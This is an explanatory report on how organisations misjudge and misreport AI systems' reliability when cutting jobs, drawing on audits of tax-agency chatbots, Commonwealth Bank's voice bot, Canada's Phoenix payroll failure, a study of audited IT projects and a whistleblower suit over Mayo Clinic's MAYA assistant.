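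Now suppose the 60 people who leave include all 50 of the experienced ones. The remaining 140 take all 1,000 calls and find 200 errors. The AI is as unreliable as before, but recorded errors have fallen by a third, from 300 to 200, which the board could easily take for an improvement. If the insurer had cut both groups in proportion, and the remaining staff still had time to look into each call, the count would have stayed at 300. Redundancy pay often rises with length of service, so an offer of voluntary redundancy may appeal most to the most experienced staff.

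Ford lost this kind of knowledge. According to Outlook Business' *Ford Calls Back Its 'Gray Beards' After Betting Too Much on AI*, the carmaker had not preserved what its experienced engineers knew before many of them left, which limited its AI's ability to detect problems early in development. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* that the 350 veterans now working on quality run mandatory weekly design reviews and reprogram AI tools that don't work well. A Ford representative described the veterans as "internal auditors".

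Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in JD Power's initial quality survey within a year. It's hard to say how much the engineers contributed, because Ford also uses an AI vision system in 33 plants and credits the combination. Ford still expects recalls to cost more than $1 billion this year.

### Nothing left to compare with

While employees still answer some routine questions, the insurer can check their answers alongside the AI's. Suppose the AI is wrong 12% of the time and the employees 8%. The insurer then rewrites its policies, and both rates rise by three points, to 15% and 11%. The new wording is probably the cause. If employees no longer answered routine questions, managers would see only the AI's error rate rise and might blame the vendor's latest update.

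They could also miss a real problem. If the AI's error rate stays at 12% while a new search tool would have cut employees' rate to 5%, the AI has fallen further behind, but the insurer's figures don't show it. Last year's employee results are a poor substitute because those employees answered last year's questions without the new tool. A firm that cuts jobs in stages can compare the AI with its employees for longer.

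The cut also adds possible explanations for bad results. If callers wait longer afterwards, the AI may be passing on more calls than the team promised, there may have been more storms than usual, or 140 people may be too few even with a good AI. A sponsor who wants to protect the project can blame the storms or the staffing level instead of the AI.

### The cost of admitting a mistake

Before the cut, a sponsor with doubts can ask for another month of testing. Afterwards, the sponsor has to propose hiring people back. Suppose that leaving a mistaken cut in place would cost the insurer $2 million, and reversing a sound one would waste $1 million. If $p$ is the probability that the cut was a mistake, the insurer should reverse it when

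$$2p > 1-p,$$

which means when $p$ is above one-third. A sponsor who minds the embarrassment of a reversal as much as a $1 million loss will wait until

$$2p > (1-p) + 1,$$

or until $p$ is above two-thirds. If the evidence puts the chance of a mistake at 50%, the insurer should bring people back, and the sponsor will argue against it.

Many sponsors would also miss a savings target. Tori Paulman, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said more than half of its enterprise clients had received a target for savings through AI, according to SmarterArticles.

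A firm can avoid the embarrassment by quietly reversing the cuts. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) describes a Gartner forecast that half of the businesses that cut customer service jobs will refill them under new names by 2027. If the insurer hired 40 "customer care specialists" a year after cutting 60 call centre jobs, callers would get help again. But its records would show a new role rather than a failed automation, so the next sponsor to propose a cut would have no record of the failure to learn from.

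### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest lender, publicly reversed an AI job cut. In June 2025, it put a voice bot on its customer enquiries line, according to the Finance Sector Union, quoted in iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. The bot verifies customers' identities, checks balances, finds out what callers want and passes them to a specialist where necessary.

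American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reports that in July the bank told the union it would cut 90 jobs and planned to replace 45 of them with the bot. The bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to MPA's *CBA culls jobs for AI ahead of Productivity Roundtable*. When the bank told the union about the cuts, it had at most two months of results from the live system.

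Staff told the Finance Sector Union that calls were in fact rising, and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union asked for evidence. It says in *We’re disputing CBA’s anti-jobs agenda in Fair Work* that the bank failed to substantiate the figure of 2,000 and refused to explain how it selected the jobs. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

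The bank reversed the cuts in August, before a hearing due on the 25th. It apologised and let the 45 employees choose between keeping their jobs, moving within the bank and leaving with a payment. The bank told Information Age that its initial assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that it should have been more thorough. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* says more specifically that management hadn't properly considered that an increase in calls would continue for several months. It also says members had called the bank's claim about falling calls "an outright lie".

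No public finding shows who inside the bank knew what. The bank and its staff could both have been right about the calls. Suppose employees were taking 50,000 calls a week before the bot arrived. If customers then made 3,000 more calls a week and the bot handled 2,000, employees would take 51,000. That is 2,000 fewer than they would have taken without the bot, but 1,000 more than before it arrived. A manager who knew about the extra calls and mentioned only the saving would have been withholding information, while one who sincerely expected the extra calls to stop would have been too optimistic.

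A second puzzle is that 2,000 calls a week is not much work for 45 people. If they all worked full time at 38 hours a week, they would supply 1,710 hours. Each call would have to last about 51 minutes to fill that time, and a balance check takes far less. The bank may have counted other savings, such as shorter calls once the bot had identified the caller, but neither its statement nor the union's account includes such a calculation. A director could therefore have questioned the cut while accepting the 2,000 figure.

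The dispute began while the 45 people still had their jobs. If they had left in July, the bank could have blamed the overtime on their departure, and the union would have had fewer members in the call centre to tell it what was happening.

Even so, the bank lost some of their knowledge. Kathryn Sullivan, one of the 45, had worked there for 25 years and spent the last few developing scripts and procedures for its messaging system, including a chatbot. In the Finance Sector Union's *CBA’s AI debacle a case study in what not to do*, she says she and her colleagues never thought the chatbot could handle the whole messaging process. She chose not to return, according to ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked*.

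Later that year, the Fair Work Commission found that the bank had not been fully transparent about job cuts, but the finding concerned 283 other jobs and whether the bank was moving them to India. *‘These jobs would have disappeared without scrutiny’* (Robbie, 2025) reports that a review found at least two of those jobs duplicated in India. The finding may make people more willing to believe the union's account of the voice bot, but it isn't evidence about the bot. The reversal also didn't change the bank's general plans. In May 2026, its chief executive, Matt Comyn, still expected smaller teams to do some of its work, according to The Star's *Top Australian banker flags job cuts as more AI tools roll out* (2026).

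### How often firms bring people back

News stories about rehiring tend to mix surveys of what has happened with forecasts of what will. According to TechSpot's subtitle, for example, studies have found that as many as half of the firms that swapped staff for AI now regret it or are hiring again, but the article's two figures of about half are predictions. The main numbers come from four publishers:

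| Publisher | Type | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Half, a recruitment firm | Survey of 2,000 hiring managers | Companies that rehired for the same roles they had eliminated | 29% |
| SHL, which sells employment tests | Survey of 2,036 employed adults | People who say their employer replaced them with AI and then asked them back | 19% in the US, 13% in the UK |
| Gartner | Forecast | Companies that cut customer service jobs and will refill them by 2027 | Half |
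| Gartner | Forecast | Employees replaced by AI whom firms will need to rehire by 2029 | 30% |
| Forrester | Forecast | AI layoffs that firms will quietly reverse | About half |

TechSpot's account of the Robert Half survey doesn't make clear whether the 29% is a share of all companies or only of those that had cut jobs. If it is a share of all companies, and half of them had cut no jobs, then 58% of the companies that cut jobs later refilled some. A company that cut 1,000 people and brought back ten could also count as having rehired.

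SHL's 19% figure for the United States is hard to believe as a national estimate. The country has roughly 160 million workers, so 19% would be about 30 million people, while TechSpot puts the layoffs blamed on generative AI over the past year in the hundreds of thousands. Some respondents may have counted a change of duties as being replaced. SHL also asked about invitations to return, so the figure doesn't show how many people went back.

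In an October 2025 Gartner survey of 321 customer service leaders, only 20% had reduced staff while adopting AI. So rehiring could be common among firms that cut jobs but still affect a small minority of firms that use AI.

Some cases don't fit the categories. ITPro reports that the payments company Klarna said its AI did the work of about 700 customer service agents, and later decided to hire more people while still using the AI. GoAuto says Ford "brought back, hired or promoted" engineers, though headlines describe it as rehiring them. Rogelberg's article doesn't say that AI had replaced these engineers, so the Ford case is better evidence that firms can undervalue experience than that they often reverse AI job cuts.

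Reversing a job cut doesn't prove that anyone misreported. Even if teams honestly and correctly estimate an 80% chance of success, one cut in five will fail. Suppose that 70 out of 100 cuts rest on honest reports like these, and firms reverse the 14 that fail. The other 30 rest on misreporting, and firms reverse half of them. A researcher who looked only at the 29 reversals could wrongly suspect the honest teams behind 14 of them, and would miss the 15 cuts based on misreporting that remain in place.

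The reasons hiring managers gave Robert Half are also consistent with honest mistakes. About 40% said AI couldn't replace institutional knowledge, 38% had underestimated the need for human quality control, and 35% were disappointed by the productivity gains. But a manager who had ignored a warning could give any of these answers.

### When workers make the AI look worse

Employees whose jobs are at risk have a reason to make the AI sound worse than they believe it is, which is called pessimistic biasing. For *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026), Writer, which sells AI agents to companies, surveyed 1,200 non-technical employees who use AI at work. Of these, 29% admitted sabotaging their company's AI strategy, and the share was 44% among Gen Z.

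"Sabotage" covered a wide range of behaviour. Angelo (2026), in *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job*, lists these examples:

- putting the company's confidential information into public AI tools
- using AI tools that the company hadn't approved
- refusing to use AI
- tampering with performance reviews
- deliberately producing poor work to make AI look less effective

Only the last two would directly falsify the evidence about how well an AI works. Neither Writer nor Angelo says what share of employees did either, so the 29% figure doesn't show how many workers fake bad results. The figure also includes employees who use unapproved chatbots, and these employees may like AI more than the company does.

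Writer also found that 35% of employees had put confidential information into public AI tools. Only 29% admitted sabotage, so many people who did one of the things on the list apparently didn't regard it as sabotage. Of those who admitted it, 30% gave fear of losing their job to AI as a reason. They make up about 9% of all employees surveyed, and most of them may not have altered any figures.

Employees can also make an AI look less useful without intending to. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) describes an experiment in which 450 people on the freelance platform Upwork sorted images into categories. They gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. A human resources specialist would help decide which 30% of them to invite back at double the pay.

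Almog told some workers that the specialist would see only how accurate their final answers were, and told others that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. The second group switched in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% in the first group, and their accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 79.1%. They switched less even though Almog had told them that the specialist would judge them on expected accuracy in the same AI-assisted task. Telling workers that the specialist knew about their strong track record made no difference.

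The workers seem to have feared that relying on the AI would make them look unsure of their own judgement. The fear had some basis. When Almog later asked returning workers to rate one another, they penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer.

The experiment tested concern about appearances rather than fear of being replaced, and nobody wrote a report about the AI. But it shows how a trial can underestimate an AI's value even when everyone is honest. If the insurer's employees can see suggested answers during calls and know that supervisors count how often they accept them, some will reject good suggestions, and the trial will show a smaller benefit than the AI could provide.

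### Why managers discount warnings

A sponsor who hears a warning has to ask how likely the same warning would be if the AI worked well. Suppose the sponsor thinks there is a 50% chance that the AI is unfit for the job, and that any employee would give a warning 90% of the time if it were. If an employee with nothing at stake would give a false warning 10% of the time, a warning from that person raises the probability to

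$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9.$$

If the sponsor believes that an employee on the redundancy list would warn of a fault 60% of the time even when there was none, the same warning from that employee raises the sponsor's estimate of the chance of a fault only to 60%. This reasoning is sensible if the assumed rate of false warnings is right, but it means that the sponsor discounts an honest employee's warning because other employees might exaggerate.

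But the sponsor may well overestimate how often at-risk employees give false warnings. In Writer's survey, 76% of executives called employee sabotage a serious threat to their company's future. If these employees would give false warnings only 20% of the time, the sponsor should be 82% sure after a warning that the AI is unfit. Sullivan says she was excited about the chatbot she helped build, which is a counterexample to the idea that such workers are always hostile.

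A warning is much harder to dismiss if the sponsor can check it without trusting the person who gives it. "The AI is useless" might be bitterness, but a list of 30 calls in which it confused floods with burst pipes can be true whoever wrote it. Similarly, whatever the motives of the Commonwealth Bank employees, the bank could check its own records for the overtime it had offered and the team leaders it had put on the phones.

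### Why opposite biases don't cancel out

It might seem that a board could listen to an overoptimistic team and pessimistic call centre staff and find the truth in the middle. Suppose the AI answers 80% of calls correctly, the team reports 90%, and the staff say 70%. The average is exactly right, but only because both sides exaggerated by the same amount and the board trusted them equally. If the team overstates by $a$, the staff understate by $b$, and the board gives the team's figure a weight of $w$, its estimate is wrong by

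$$wa - (1-w)b.$$

If the team and the staff each exaggerate by ten points, and the board gives the team's figure three times as much weight, the board would believe 85%. In practice, the board may give the staff's figure no weight, because the team's report goes to the board while staff complaints usually go to a supervisor. When the 60 employees leave, the firm also loses some of the people most likely to contradict the team.

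If the board instead subtracted ten points from whatever the team reports, it would treat an honest report of 80% as 70%, which would give the team a reason to report 90% next time. Similarly, if the sponsor assumes that half of every complaint is exaggeration, an honest employee has a reason to exaggerate.

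## What audits find and how audited teams respond

The insurer's board can send internal audit to check the calls, because averaging the team's report with the staff's complaints won't show how reliable the AI is. An auditor can read the call log without going through the sponsor, and has less to lose than the team if the AI turns out to be unreliable.

### How an auditor would check the insurer's AI

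The auditor first finds out who owns the system: who can switch it off, who receives complaints about it and who answers for its mistakes. The sponsor may think the vendor watches for wrong answers, while the vendor's contract leaves that to the insurer. Asking each of them separately would reveal the mismatch. But the person listed as the owner on an organisation chart may never look at the calls.

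Next, the auditor recalculates the reported figures from the raw records. This catches bad arithmetic and wrong labels, such as a containment rate presented as a resolution rate. But an accurate figure can still mislead, as the Social Security Administration's average speed of answer did, and the records themselves may be wrong.

The auditor looks for wrong answers by checking what the AI said in a random sample of calls against the policy documents. If 12% of the answers are wrong, a sample of 400 will usually give an error rate within about three percentage points of that. The auditor has to draw the sample personally, because a team that picks the calls could leave out the storm weeks. The check still misses errors the auditor doesn't recognise, and the experienced staff who would recognise them may have left.

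The auditor can also collect complaints from the claims department and trace each one to the original call. This can find rare errors that the random sample was too small to include. It misses customers who never complain, including those who never learn that their answer was wrong. If one wrong answer in 50 leads to a complaint, 20 complaints suggest about 1,000 wrong answers, but the auditor needs the random sample to estimate that ratio.

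Finally, the auditor tests whether management learns of errors. Suppose call centre staff recorded 30 wrong answers in June. If 25 of them appear in the implementing team's log, six in its report to the sponsor and none in the board paper, most were left out when the team reported to the sponsor. The team may have hidden the errors, or it may have thought the sponsor wanted only a summary. A board paper doesn't need to list 30 calls, so the auditor should also check whether it gives an error rate consistent with them. This test can't detect errors that nobody recorded.

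### Re-checking answers at Canada's tax agency

The result of a re-check depends heavily on which questions the auditors ask. The Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025) found that when auditors phoned the tax agency's human agents in early 2025 with general questions about individual taxes, only 17% of the answers were accurate. The agency had reported accuracy and call quality rates of over 87% for its human agents since 2019.

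The two figures cover different calls. About a fifth of calls are general enquiries, and the rest concern the caller's own account. In recordings of real calls about individual taxes, the auditors found that agents correctly answered 50% of general questions and 93% of account questions. Weighted by the share of each type of call, that would be about 84% overall, close to the agency's figure. An auditor who tested the insurer's AI only on floods could get a similarly low score for a system that handles most calls well.

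The auditors also re-checked 51 of the agency's own quality evaluations. Based on their percentages, the agency had rated 45 of the calls accurate and complete, while the auditors rated 43 accurate but only 34 complete. At the insurer, an AI's answer would be accurate but incomplete if it said that a policy covers burst pipes but left out that the customer must report the damage within 30 days.

The Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot, Charlie, answered two of the auditors' six questions correctly, while other public AI tools answered five. According to iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025), Charlie had met a 70% accuracy threshold in internal testing. A chatbot with 70% accuracy would get two or fewer of six questions right about 7% of the time, so the audit casts doubt on the internal result but doesn't refute it.

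The version of Charlie that the auditors tested followed fixed rules (CFJC Today, *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI*, 2025). In November 2025, the agency moved to a generative version, which it says was about 90% accurate in tests before release. According to iPhone in Canada, the agency said it couldn't confirm accuracy in real use without reviewing every interaction. But reviewing a random sample would give a good estimate.

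The agency's satisfaction figure missed problems that appeared in complaints. The agency reported that 77% of callers were satisfied, but it surveyed callers from less than 2% of answered calls and nobody who failed to reach an agent. Over three years, complaints about the contact centres' service rose by 145%. In the last of those years, the number of agents fell by 22%, and the agency sent 8.6 million calls to automated services without offering an agent, up from 1.4 million the year before. The complaint total doesn't show whether people were complaining about waits, automation or wrong answers, so somebody would have to trace each complaint to its cause.

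The agency did little with the errors it found. It spent over 130,000 hours evaluating calls in 2024–25, which led to only 2,200 hours of coaching, feedback or training. The auditors also found that when an evaluator marked an answer as wrong, nobody went back to the caller to correct it.

In *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), the Canada Revenue Agency accepted the audit's findings but asked parliament to consider "certain nuances". It also announced that its generative chatbot would soon draw on more than 18,000 web pages instead of 6,000.

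### Evidence that nobody collected

Recent audits of automated systems in the US government have mostly found that evidence was missing because nobody had collected it, rather than concealed by somebody who knowingly kept it from the people who needed it. A board gets no warning in either case, but only concealment is misreporting.

TIGTA, the inspector general for the US tax agency (the IRS), examined the chat services of the agency's debt collection function in *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026). These include a chatbot, which gives preprogrammed answers and doesn't use generative AI, and a live chat with employees. The IRS made the live chat permanent in June 2025 without assessing whether it worked, and had no performance measures for either service. IRS officials had credited chatbots with reducing demand for the agency's phone lines, but TIGTA found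 that they had no analysis to support this.

The IRS had monthly statistics, but some were impossible. One record showed an employee handling 603 live chats at once, although the software was supposed to allow only three. Officials suggested that employees were leaving finished chats open, but a working limit should have prevented that many open chats too. By December 2025, neither the IRS nor its vendor had found the cause.

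The totals didn't match either. For 2023 and 2024, the reports showed 613,056 live chats and 635,684 codes recording how chats had ended, though each chat should have had one code. Managers knew about the mismatch but hadn't investigated it. The auditors found that employees were closing some chats without a code and giving others several.

TIGTA classified 46% of the chats as resolved. The share would be 58% under the IRS's method, which leaves out people who gave up before reaching an employee. "Resolved" includes chats in which the employee referred the taxpayer to another part of the IRS.

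The chatbot asked users whether its information had helped and told them that the IRS was collecting their feedback to improve the service. When the auditors asked for the results, officials said that they neither collected nor reviewed the answers. The auditors then ran their own test. For 44 of the 53 search terms they tried, the chatbot either failed to recognise the term or gave an insufficient response, and in some cases it displayed computer code. Taxpayers may rarely type some of those terms, so the result isn't an error rate for real use, but the IRS could have run the same test at any time since 2021.

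IRS managers agreed to all nine of the auditors' recommendations, but they promised only to identify options and make recommendations for checking whether the chat data are accurate.

The IRS also had trouble keeping track of its AI projects, according to an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the GAO counted 126 uses of AI at the IRS, up from ten in 2022, and that 49 were operational. The IRS didn't know whether some projects were active, paused or cancelled. It counted 25 million chatbot and voice bot sessions in one filing season, but a count of sessions doesn't show how many taxpayers got the right answer. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, a watchdog inside the IRS, has recommended measuring taxpayers' experience with these bots. It also says the survey after phone calls misses some unsuccessful contacts,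 such as disconnected calls.

At the US Department of Veterans Affairs, clinical staff use two general-purpose AI chat tools to draft medical notes and summarise patients' care. The department's inspector general's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) found that the department didn't label AI-written notes and that its system for reporting medical errors had no specific way to report those involving AI. If an AI-written note wrongly says that a patient has no allergies, investigators could record the mistake without learning that AI wrote the note.

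It was also unclear who was responsible for the tools. Two offices coordinated the department's health AI but had no formal relationship with each other, and neither had worked with the department's patient safety centre on introducing the chat tools. Department leaders compared the tools to search engines and stressed users' responsibility. Yet they had classified another AI tool for writing clinical notes as "high-impact", a category that requires testing before use. In a preliminary memo in January, VA OIG (2026) warned that the department had no process for tracking AI risks and therefore no feedback loop for detecting patterns of error. The department then began work on a way to report AI-related events.

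Nobody had calculated an error rate for the chatbots or chat tools, so neither inspector general describes anyone hiding one. A manager at either agency could truthfully have said that they knew of no serious problem.

### Phoenix and the warnings that stopped short

The officials who built Phoenix, a payroll system for Canada's federal government, had plenty of evidence that it wasn't ready. The Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) reconstructs what they knew and whom they told, partly from the emails of ten senior executives. Phoenix is conventional software rather than AI, but the government cut jobs expecting it to work.

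The government planned to eliminate about 1,200 pay advisers' jobs and employ 460 advisers at a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. It expected this and the new pay software, Phoenix, to save about $70 million a year. Each adviser had been handling the pay files of 184 employees. The plan assumed that each would handle 200 files after the move to Miramichi and 400 once Phoenix was running.

By July 2015, seven months before Phoenix launched, the Miramichi advisers could handle only about 150 files each. Many experienced advisers hadn't moved there, and their replacements lacked training. At that rate, the 184,000 files bound for Miramichi would have needed about 1,230 advisers, slightly more than the number of jobs the government was eliminating. The three executives in charge of Phoenix neither hired more advisers nor revised the expected benefits.

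In 2012, IBM estimated that Phoenix would cost $274 million to build and introduce, but the approved budget was $155 million. The executives removed or postponed more than 100 functions, including the processing of retroactive pay, instead of asking for more money. They also decided not to test some of the remaining functions. The auditors later reviewed 111 of the functions planned for launch and found that 30 were missing and about 16 of the rest had failed tests that nobody repeated. The executives also cancelled the only pilot, because Phoenix had major defects and rescheduling the pilot would have delayed the launch.

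An outside review could still have stopped the launch. The department responsible hired S.i. Systems to judge whether Phoenix was ready, but the project's executives helped write the interview questions and choose the interviewees, and they approved both lists. All the approved interviewees were project staff. The reviewers concluded that Phoenix was ready, even though they had found untested contingency plans and unresolved security risks.

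The Treasury Board Secretariat, a separate government body, commissioned its own review from the research firm Gartner. Gartner warned that Phoenix might not pay people accurately or on time, and recommended starting with a few departments and running the old system in parallel. The secretariat passed the report on before the launch, but the executives didn't act on it.

Senior officials heard a much more reassuring account:

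- On 29 January 2016, the department briefed more than 30 deputy ministers and associate deputy ministers, the top civil servants across government. Fourteen departments and agencies had just raised significant concerns. The presenters, who included Phoenix executives, said that these problems were solved or that procedures were in place to solve them. They did disclose more than 100 defects, but said that staff could work around them manually.
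- On 18 February, the executives told their own deputy minister that everything was ready. Neither they nor their briefing papers mentioned the significant problems they knew about, including Gartner's warnings.
- On 24 February, Phoenix went live in 34 departments and agencies.

By June 2017, employees had received too much or too little pay by a total of more than $520 million.

The deputy minister had no independent source of information. Phoenix executives, or people who reported to them, chaired ten of the project's 11 committees. Departmental files showed plans for four internal audits of Phoenix, but the internal auditors carried out none.

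The Phoenix case looks much more like concealment than anything in the IRS audit, because the evidence existed and the executives left it out. But the Auditor General of Canada also questioned whether the executives fully understood how serious the problems were. Someone who believed the manual workarounds would work could have called Phoenix ready without lying. That belief is a weaker explanation for why they left out Gartner's warning, which any deputy minister would have wanted to hear before approving a payroll system for 290,000 people.

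### How scrutiny can make reports worse

Regular independent audits might have helped Phoenix, but teams can mislead auditors too. Keil and colleagues studied nine IT projects in one US state, all under an oversight board that could cut off their funding. The board's quality assurance staff acted as auditors and reviewed each project's monthly reports. The researchers held 118 interviews with 95 people, including managers, programmers, users, contractors and the auditors, and found misreporting on eight of the nine projects. The board had rated eight of the nine "green", meaning routine, when the researchers chose the projects.

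The oversight board sponsored the study, and the board's managers asked the agencies to cooperate. Some employees may have admitted less as a result, although the researchers promised them anonymity. The sponsorship doesn't seem to have made the findings favorable to the board, since the researchers blamed the board's methods as well as the teams.

Keil and colleagues describe a "self-reinforcing cycle of distrust", which they illustrate with a public safety system. The agency's former head of IT had built a different system without the board's approval. The board found out just before that system's launch and questioned the new head of IT in public. Staff on the public safety project believed the board had treated their agency more harshly ever since, so they began to answer only what the auditors asked.

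In one meeting, an auditor asked a project manager whether he had a schedule for which counties would get the system next. He said no, as the team had known the order for a month but hadn't set the dates. The state's chief technology officer was soon phoning the agency, whose head complained that the team didn't even have a schedule. The auditors took such episodes as signs of deceit or incompetence and asked more questions. Staff saw this as further persecution and became more guarded. The board eventually withdrew its approval for the project and allowed only further planning.

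The researchers identified five tactics that teams used to avoid scrutiny:

| Tactic | On the state's projects | How it might look at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Selective highlighting | A supervisor reported a training plan that couldn't fit before the deadline, without pointing this out | The error rate for storm weeks appears only in an appendix |
| Reclassifying information | A team described $500,000 as money for data records and spent some of it on hardware and training | Hours that staff spend correcting the AI appear as "training" |
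| Redefining deliverables | Managers delivered each release on time, but with fewer functions than promised | The AI launches on time but answers only questions about the progress of claims |
| Selecting numbers | A manager reported contractors' pay at the budgeted $60 an hour, whatever they really cost | The team reports the vendor's expected error rate instead of the measured one |
| Working with labels | Agencies split projects into parts too small for the board to oversee | The team calls a live system a "pilot" to avoid the usual checks |

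The auditors had more than 100 checks of their own. They distrusted reports that arrived at the last minute, milestones that vanished without explanation, and projects whose intermediate dates kept moving while the final date stayed the same. When the researchers asked two of them to rate their confidence in the reports from 33 projects, the ratings ranged from 40% to 90%, and the most common was 70%. The auditors hesitated to call anyone a liar, and one described the teams as "just withholding".

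The auditors generally spent more effort on reports they trusted less, which could let a skilful team escape attention. One auditor said the team with the $500,000 hadn't tried to hide anything. The auditors didn't know that another project's team had reported unfinished work as complete, so they gave that project little attention.

The earlier calculation can explain this cycle. Better checking deterred the insurer's team leader from overstating reliability by raising the expected loss from doing so to $45,000, above the $40,000 cost of honesty. But if the auditors humiliate anyone who admits a problem, and the leader would pay $10,000 to avoid that, honesty costs $50,000 and the leader is again better off overstating.

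The study can't show that auditing increased misreporting overall, because it had no unaudited projects for comparison. The teams might have hidden more without the board. Private companies also rarely question project managers in public meetings, though many of the state's employees resented being questioned in private almost as much.

On the one project without any misreporting, staff had met the auditors and agreed on what the reports should contain. Keil and colleagues say in one place that this project showed no sign of the cycle, but in another that all nine projects showed at least part of it. Despite honest reporting, the project's expected cost rose from $26 million to $100 million, and the board still rated it green overall partway through the study.

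The researchers suggest that the cycle could be broken if each side revealed its methods to the other, but they didn't test this. The auditors had asked the researchers to keep the list of checks secret, for fear that teams would tailor their reports to it. That risk depends on the check. If the insurer's team knows that auditors will compare randomly chosen calls with the policy documents, the easiest way to pass is to make the AI's answers correct, but if it knows that auditors distrust late reports, it can send a misleading one early.

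## What whistleblowing cases show

Auditors can miss what a team keeps from them, but an employee who knows what the team left out could bypass their managers and tell the legal department, a regulator, a court or a journalist.

Suppose an analyst on the insurer's implementing team finds the 6,000 wrong answers a month and tells the sponsor, who leaves them out of the board paper. Telling the sponsor again would achieve little. The analyst's manager may have approved the paper, and the 60 job cuts may be only weeks away.

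Going further could be expensive for the analyst. If the analyst earns $80,000 a year, and complaining brings a 30% chance of losing the job and spending a year out of work, the expected loss is $24,000. If the complaint gets the AI fixed three months sooner, callers avoid 18,000 wrong answers. At an average harm of $20 each, callers save $360,000, but the analyst receives none of it.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examines 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. Of the employees who revealed a fraud and whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, quit under pressure or seen their responsibilities change. Employees who stayed anonymous may have fared better.

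### The Mayo Clinic's AI assistant

Traci Tamiko Eto sued the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital system, in federal court in Minnesota on 6 July 2026. Almost everything known about the case comes from her complaint. Romero (2026), in *AI expert alleges Mayo Clinic fired her over compliance complaints*, notes that none of the allegations has been proved.

Eto joined Mayo in December 2023 as director of research operations, in charge of 36 employees and three managers. Her job included bringing Mayo's research into line with new federal standards for AI. In early 2024, Eto questioned whether Mayo had properly reviewed how it removed patients' identities from their data. According to MPR News' *Lawsuit alleges Mayo Clinic cuts corners with AI*, Eto alleges that her supervisor didn't dispute the substance of this concern but said that another review would slow research and make Mayo lose its competitive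 advantage.

DHInsights' *Whistleblower lawsuit claims Mayo Clinic’s AI puts patient data, safety at risk* (2026) gives the fullest account of the allegations about error rates, which concern MAYA, an AI assistant for Mayo's staff. In November 2024, Eto reported that a team studying MAYA had overstated its abilities, deleted unfavourable results and used medical software without regulatory clearance. Eto says ten other whistleblower reports raised similar concerns, including that the team was trying to hide a 67% error rate.

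Eto alleges that two Mayo executives approved the study anyway and exempted it from inspection by the institutional review board, the committee that vets research on people. When Eto asked why, one of them allegedly answered that fixing the problem would take "political capital" he wasn't willing to use. If Eto is right, the warnings reached people who could act on them, and the deaf effect was a bigger obstacle than the mum effect.

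Eto took the concerns to Mayo's legal department in February 2025. The complaint describes what followed:

- Within days, managers began leaving Eto out of leadership meetings. An engineering director later warned her that senior leaders had given "marching orders" to get rid of her.
- In March, Eto received a $7,000 raise, to about $166,000, and a note of thanks. Within weeks, managers called her a poor "cultural fit" and told her to resign or face consequences in her personnel file.
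- In April, Mayo put Eto on a performance improvement plan. The human resources department found that the plan didn't break company policy, after what Eto calls a cursory review.
- In July, Mayo took away Eto's supervisory role. She went on medical leave, which Mayo had at first refused.
- On 2 September, Mayo told Eto that it was cutting her position. She says the cut affected nobody else.
- Eto applied for 15 other jobs at Mayo and got one interview. Her employment ended on 1 December 2025.

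The raise could help either side. It suggests that Mayo was satisfied with Eto's work shortly before managers began to criticise it, which makes the criticism look like a pretext. But it came after the report to the legal department, when, by Eto's account, the retaliation had already started. A large employer may decide raises months in advance, so when Mayo approved this one could matter more than when Eto received it.

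MedCity News reports a further allegation that Mayo kept a "ghost file" marking Eto as ineligible for rehire. Other employees who believed such files existed might stay silent even if their current managers were sympathetic.

Mayo has not answered the MAYA allegations in detail. A spokesperson said in a statement to Fierce Healthcare (*Former Mayo Clinic research director sues system over alleged retaliation*) that privacy, security, transparency and compliance were "embedded throughout our processes" and that Mayo's research follows the law, but declined to comment on the litigation.

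*Mayo Clinic sued over AI privacy concerns*, a Paubox article citing the local Post Bulletin newspaper, reports that Mayo has also asked the court to dismiss the case. The judge was still considering the request when Paubox wrote. At this stage a judge normally assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether the alleged conduct would break the law, so a ruling for either side would not show whether anyone deleted results.

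### What the 67% might have measured

Neither MPR News nor DHInsights explains what counted as an error or how many answers the study team checked. Mayo Clinic describes the clinical version of MAYA as a way to ask questions about patients' records in ordinary language. It also lists a study of how well MAYA helps Mayo employees retrieve data. This may be the study in the complaint, but the listing gives no results.

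The same 67% could describe very different tools. Suppose each question asks for three facts about a patient, such as a drug, its dose and the date of the prescription. If MAYA gets each fact right 69% of the time, and its errors are independent, the share of answers with at least one error is

$$1 - 0.69^3 \approx 0.67.$$

An error rate of 67% per answer would then correspond to 31% per fact. Either rate would be alarming if doctors relied on the answers without checking them. But the 67% might come from questions the team chose because they were hard, or from an early version that Mayo never meant to keep.

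Deleting results isn't always dishonest either. Suppose the team tested MAYA on 300 questions. An early version got 140 of the first 150 wrong, and an improved version got 60 of the other 150 wrong, for an overall error rate of 67%. Dropping the first batch would lower the rate to 40%. That would be a fair account of the current version if the team disclosed the change, but the team would be misreporting if it said nothing or dropped wrong answers because they were wrong. The original results and a record of who deleted what, and when, could show which happened.

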